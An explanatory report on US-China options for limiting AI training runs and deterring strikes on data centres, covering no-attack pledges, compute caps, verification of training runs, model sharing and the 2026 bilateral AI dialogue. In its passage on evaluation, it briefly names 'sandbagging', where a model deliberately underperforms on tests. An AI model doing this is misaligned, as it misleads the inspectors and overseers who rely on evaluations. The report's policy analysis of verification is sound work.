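The United States and China could adopt the same definition of a protected AI site, such as any data centre with more than 100 megawatts of AI hardware. Satellites can already find sites of that size, so a list of them would reveal little. Neither government would have to persuade the other that its clusters were civilian. However, a state could shelter command systems inside a protected data centre. If the parties excluded sites that run defence workloads, they would again have to verify that military and civilian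 work were separate.

The claim that a leading cluster is a military asset rests on four premises, and a no-attack pledge addresses only the last, that the site remains a target after defence work has moved out. A rival that has promised not to attack may still believe that the model could bring a large advantage, that the cluster is the bottleneck, and that civilian intent does not remove the danger.

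In the rough formula for a preventive attack, the pledge raises C, the cost of attacking, because the attacker would also be breaking a treaty. If that added 5 to the cost of 20 in the earlier example, an open strike on a shared site would be worthwhile only if p, the chance of a decisive advantage, exceeded 0.67 instead of 0.5. That might restrain a government with moderate fears, but the embarrassment of breaking a promise would hardly stop one convinced that it was about to lose its independence.

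India and Pakistan had reasons of their own to keep their agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Bombing a reactor could spread radioactive material across the border, whereas attacking a data centre causes no fallout. By the time the agreement took effect, each country could probably build nuclear weapons, so destroying one plant would not have disarmed the other. Covert sabotage is also harder to address in a pledge on AI, because American and Chinese negotiators would have to decide whether malware that spoils a training run without breaking any equipment counts as "damage".

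### Where uranium and weights differ

The inspectors' balance works because removing 25 kg of uranium leaves the plant with 25 kg less. When someone copies a model's weights, the original files don't change, so no measurement at the data centre reveals the copying. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that once other states know a dangerous model exists, its owner might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy, even if it had.

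There is also no agreed quantity that marks danger. The 25 kg figure comes from physics and manufacturing experience, and scientists in any country can check it. Proposals for AI usually count the arithmetic operations in a training run, but governments have chosen different thresholds. The European Union's is a tenth of the one in President Biden's revoked order, and neither government claimed that a model becomes dangerous exactly at its threshold. Operation counts measure how much computation went into a model, not the capabilities that a rival fears.

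A developer often learns what a model can do only after training, and outside experts can misjudge it too, as AISI did in its forecast for its hardest simulated network. Inspectors could test checkpoints during a run, but a partly trained model may lack an ability that appears after further training. *Verification for International AI Governance* also lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability in a test, among the open problems of evaluation.

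Chips are more like uranium than weights are. They are physical objects, a few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones, and Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore rely on tracking chips and what they compute.

### Capping the size of training runs

The draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. This is a tenth of the European threshold, so the treaty would stop companies from training anything like today's frontier models. Most of the draft concerns monitoring, but it also provides for air strikes.

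States would first gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into data centres that other parties could monitor. They would track new chips from the factory so that only monitored sites received them. Equipment in the data centres would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. The treaty would also restrict research that weakened the cap, such as new ways to train models with less computing. Companies could keep running existing models, which Barnett believes are not catastrophically dangerous.

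The limit on unmonitored clusters has to be very low. Nvidia's H100, a typical AI chip of 2022, does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour during training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the cap in about seven hours, while 16 of them, about the size of cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, would need nearly five years.

A cap would address the premise that a frontier model may bring a large military advantage, because nobody could lawfully train a model stronger than the cap allowed. It would also remove the need to determine anyone's intentions, since the same limit would bind companies and armies. But the cap depends on the bottleneck premise. If developers could build a dangerous model without a large cluster, neither the cap nor bombing the cluster would prevent it.

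More efficient training methods could bring that about. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs R operations today and the requirement falls by a factor g each year, the time until developers can train it under a cap of K operations is:

t = ln(R/K) / ln(g)

For a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today and a cap of 10²⁴, t is about 4.2 years if g is 3, two years if g is 10, and just over one year if g is 60. The parties would have to lower the cap repeatedly and search for ever smaller clusters, or prevent the discoveries, so Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on research. Barnett suggests that inspectors could interview researchers regularly. He thinks relatively few people can advance the frontier, so it would be hard to recruit leading researchers into a secret programme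 without anyone noticing. Even so, a government would struggle to prove that it had no classified AI project.

Developers might also learn to train one large model across many small clusters, each within the limit. Inspectors could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or by watching internet traffic for the data that clusters must exchange during such training, though Barnett accepts that capable adversaries might hide this traffic.

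Breakout is a problem here too, because under the cap a state would keep its chips, as Iran kept its centrifuges, and could leave the treaty and start a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 29 days on 100,000 H100s and 289 days on 10,000. A developer could shorten this by continuing from its strongest existing model, much as a stock of partly enriched uranium shortens the time needed to make a bomb. Limiting the number of chips in one cluster would lengthen the warning time more reliably than limiting what the chips are used for.

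Gathering chips in known places also makes them easier to bomb if the agreement collapses. Supporters of MAIM, the proposed regime of mutual sabotage, would welcome that, but a state that was ahead and distrusted its rival would probably see it as a reason not to join. Some governments might prepare for a cap by buying extra chips and hiding them, and others might refuse to open military data centres, as Barnett warns. A few thousand hidden chips could be enough for a run well above the limit.

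### Checking what a developer trained

Other proposals would let large training runs continue but regulate their content, for example by banning training for particular weapons or requiring tests for dangerous abilities before release. Harack and colleagues, an international group led from Oxford, estimated which agreements states could verify if they started immediately and which would take five years of serious work.

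| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of work? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Rules on data centres are therefore more promising than rules on weapons, which move around and are things armed forces are reluctant to show anyone. The estimate is also meant to be cautious, so it assumes that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that armed forces use AI for secret work. A "yes" answer still depends on states paying for equipment that does not yet exist.

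*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out in more detail what inspectors would have to establish. They would check that each declared run happened as the developer described it and that the resulting model had the properties it was supposed to have. They would also have to rule out undeclared runs, whether inside known data centres or at hidden ones.

Checking a declared run might work as follows. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run and records the data and code used between them. Inspectors pick some of these segments at random and repeat them on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the records are honest, the inspectors should be able to get from one checkpoint to the next. If inspectors repeat a share s of the segments and the developer has falsified k of them, the chance of catching at least one is roughly:

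1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If the developer has falsified 50 segments, repeating 1% of the run gives about a 39% chance of catching at least one, and repeating 5% gives about 92%. For a run on 100,000 chips, repeating 5% would occupy 5,000 trusted chips for as long as the original run. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design data or code to fool this kind of check, a problem they list as unsolved.

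Inspectors could look for undeclared runs by comparing the computing a site could have done with the computing its owner declared. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the owner can account for only 200 million, the missing 16 million would be enough for about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, 23 times Scher and colleagues' cap. To enforce that cap, inspectors would have to account for the cluster's time to within about 0.3%. A rule meant to catch only runs as large as today's largest could tolerate much bigger errors.

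Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to collect such evidence: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The interception devices and power sensors could work with existing chips, but using the built-in security features might mean replacing chips that are insecure. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress.

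These checks would bear mainly on the premise that civilian intent does not remove the danger. An inspector could confirm that a company had trained its model on public text and code, with no classified data and no exercises in planning air strikes. This would make a claim of civilian purpose much more believable, but the premise would still hold, because training a model to help ordinary programmers can also make it able to break into networks.

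Test results come closer to what a rival fears. Trusted tests could reassure the rival if they showed that a model was no better than those it already had, but if the model was far better, an honest report would confirm the fear while the weights were still on one site. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may verify a technical rule perfectly and still miss the policy concern behind it. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on what happens when a model passes a dangerous threshold, for example that its developer must stop the run or give others access.

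### Sharing the model or its results

A developer could give a rival government access to the model through a monitored service, or hand over the weights. Either would weaken the premise that the model gives a large advantage to the state that controls it, because the rival could use the same model.

Access through a service is easy to withdraw, and the owner could keep a stronger version, or one without refusals, for itself. Handing over the weights avoids both problems but cannot be undone, and the recipient could adapt the model for its own armed forces. Harack and colleagues consider this the main limit on agreements to transfer knowledge or resources. Some of these agreements can be verified now, but the sender must still accept the risk of misuse. Sharing does not address a government's fear of loss of control, and it might increase the danger by giving more people a model that nobody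 can reliably direct.

States could instead train the model together. Harack and colleagues judge agreements to pool resources highly verifiable, because members of a joint institution see enough of its work to know how it uses their contributions. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which in the 1950s put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority. Those industries had supplied both world wars. But the members had become allies and one had just lost a war, whereas the United States and China are rivals of similar strength.

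A similar attempt with nuclear energy failed. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, and offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A country with the only advanced model would face the same dispute over who gives something up first, so an agreement would be easier to reach before any run had succeeded.

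Giving notice of a run would be a lighter obligation for the parties. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have promised to warn each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Governments could announce the start, size and expected end of large training runs, and report test results afterwards. This could prevent false alarms, but it does not address any of the four premises. Announcing the expected end might also help an attacker, since the best time to strike a developer without off-site checkpoints is shortly before the run ends.

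### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue under Trump's second administration in September 2026, as part of their trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry announced the dialogue on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides.

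After President Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Trump prefers that term for AI in general. This usage could complicate any later agreement on training runs, which would need a separate word for the few models that might be decisive.

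Neither announcement defined an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says a likely trigger would be an AI agent entering websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. He says both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a similar agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the November round to settle how to grade AI risks, which events to report and how quickly, and what would follow if a government failed to report one.

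On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. This is the part of the talks closest to rules on training runs. Shared testing methods would give the two governments a common way to describe what a model can do, which any agreement based on capability would need. But exchanging methods does not oblige either government to disclose results.

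Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general. In it, Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

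VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement on military decisions appeared in no written statement after the talks. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Even a detailed version would govern the use of AI in war, so it would not reassure a government that feared a model still in training. Under such a rule, a person could still order an attack with an overwhelmingly powerful model as easily as with an ordinary one.

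American chip policy limits training, but only in China. On 16 November the Commerce Department again tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. If the controls work, they lower the chance that a Chinese run produces a decisive model, which may calm American fears. But they do not reassure Beijing about American runs, and a Chinese strategist could read them as evidence that Washington intends to keep its lead.

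Rules binding both countries still look distant. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. The Taiwanese report put the next round of the dialogue on 27 November, and the two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
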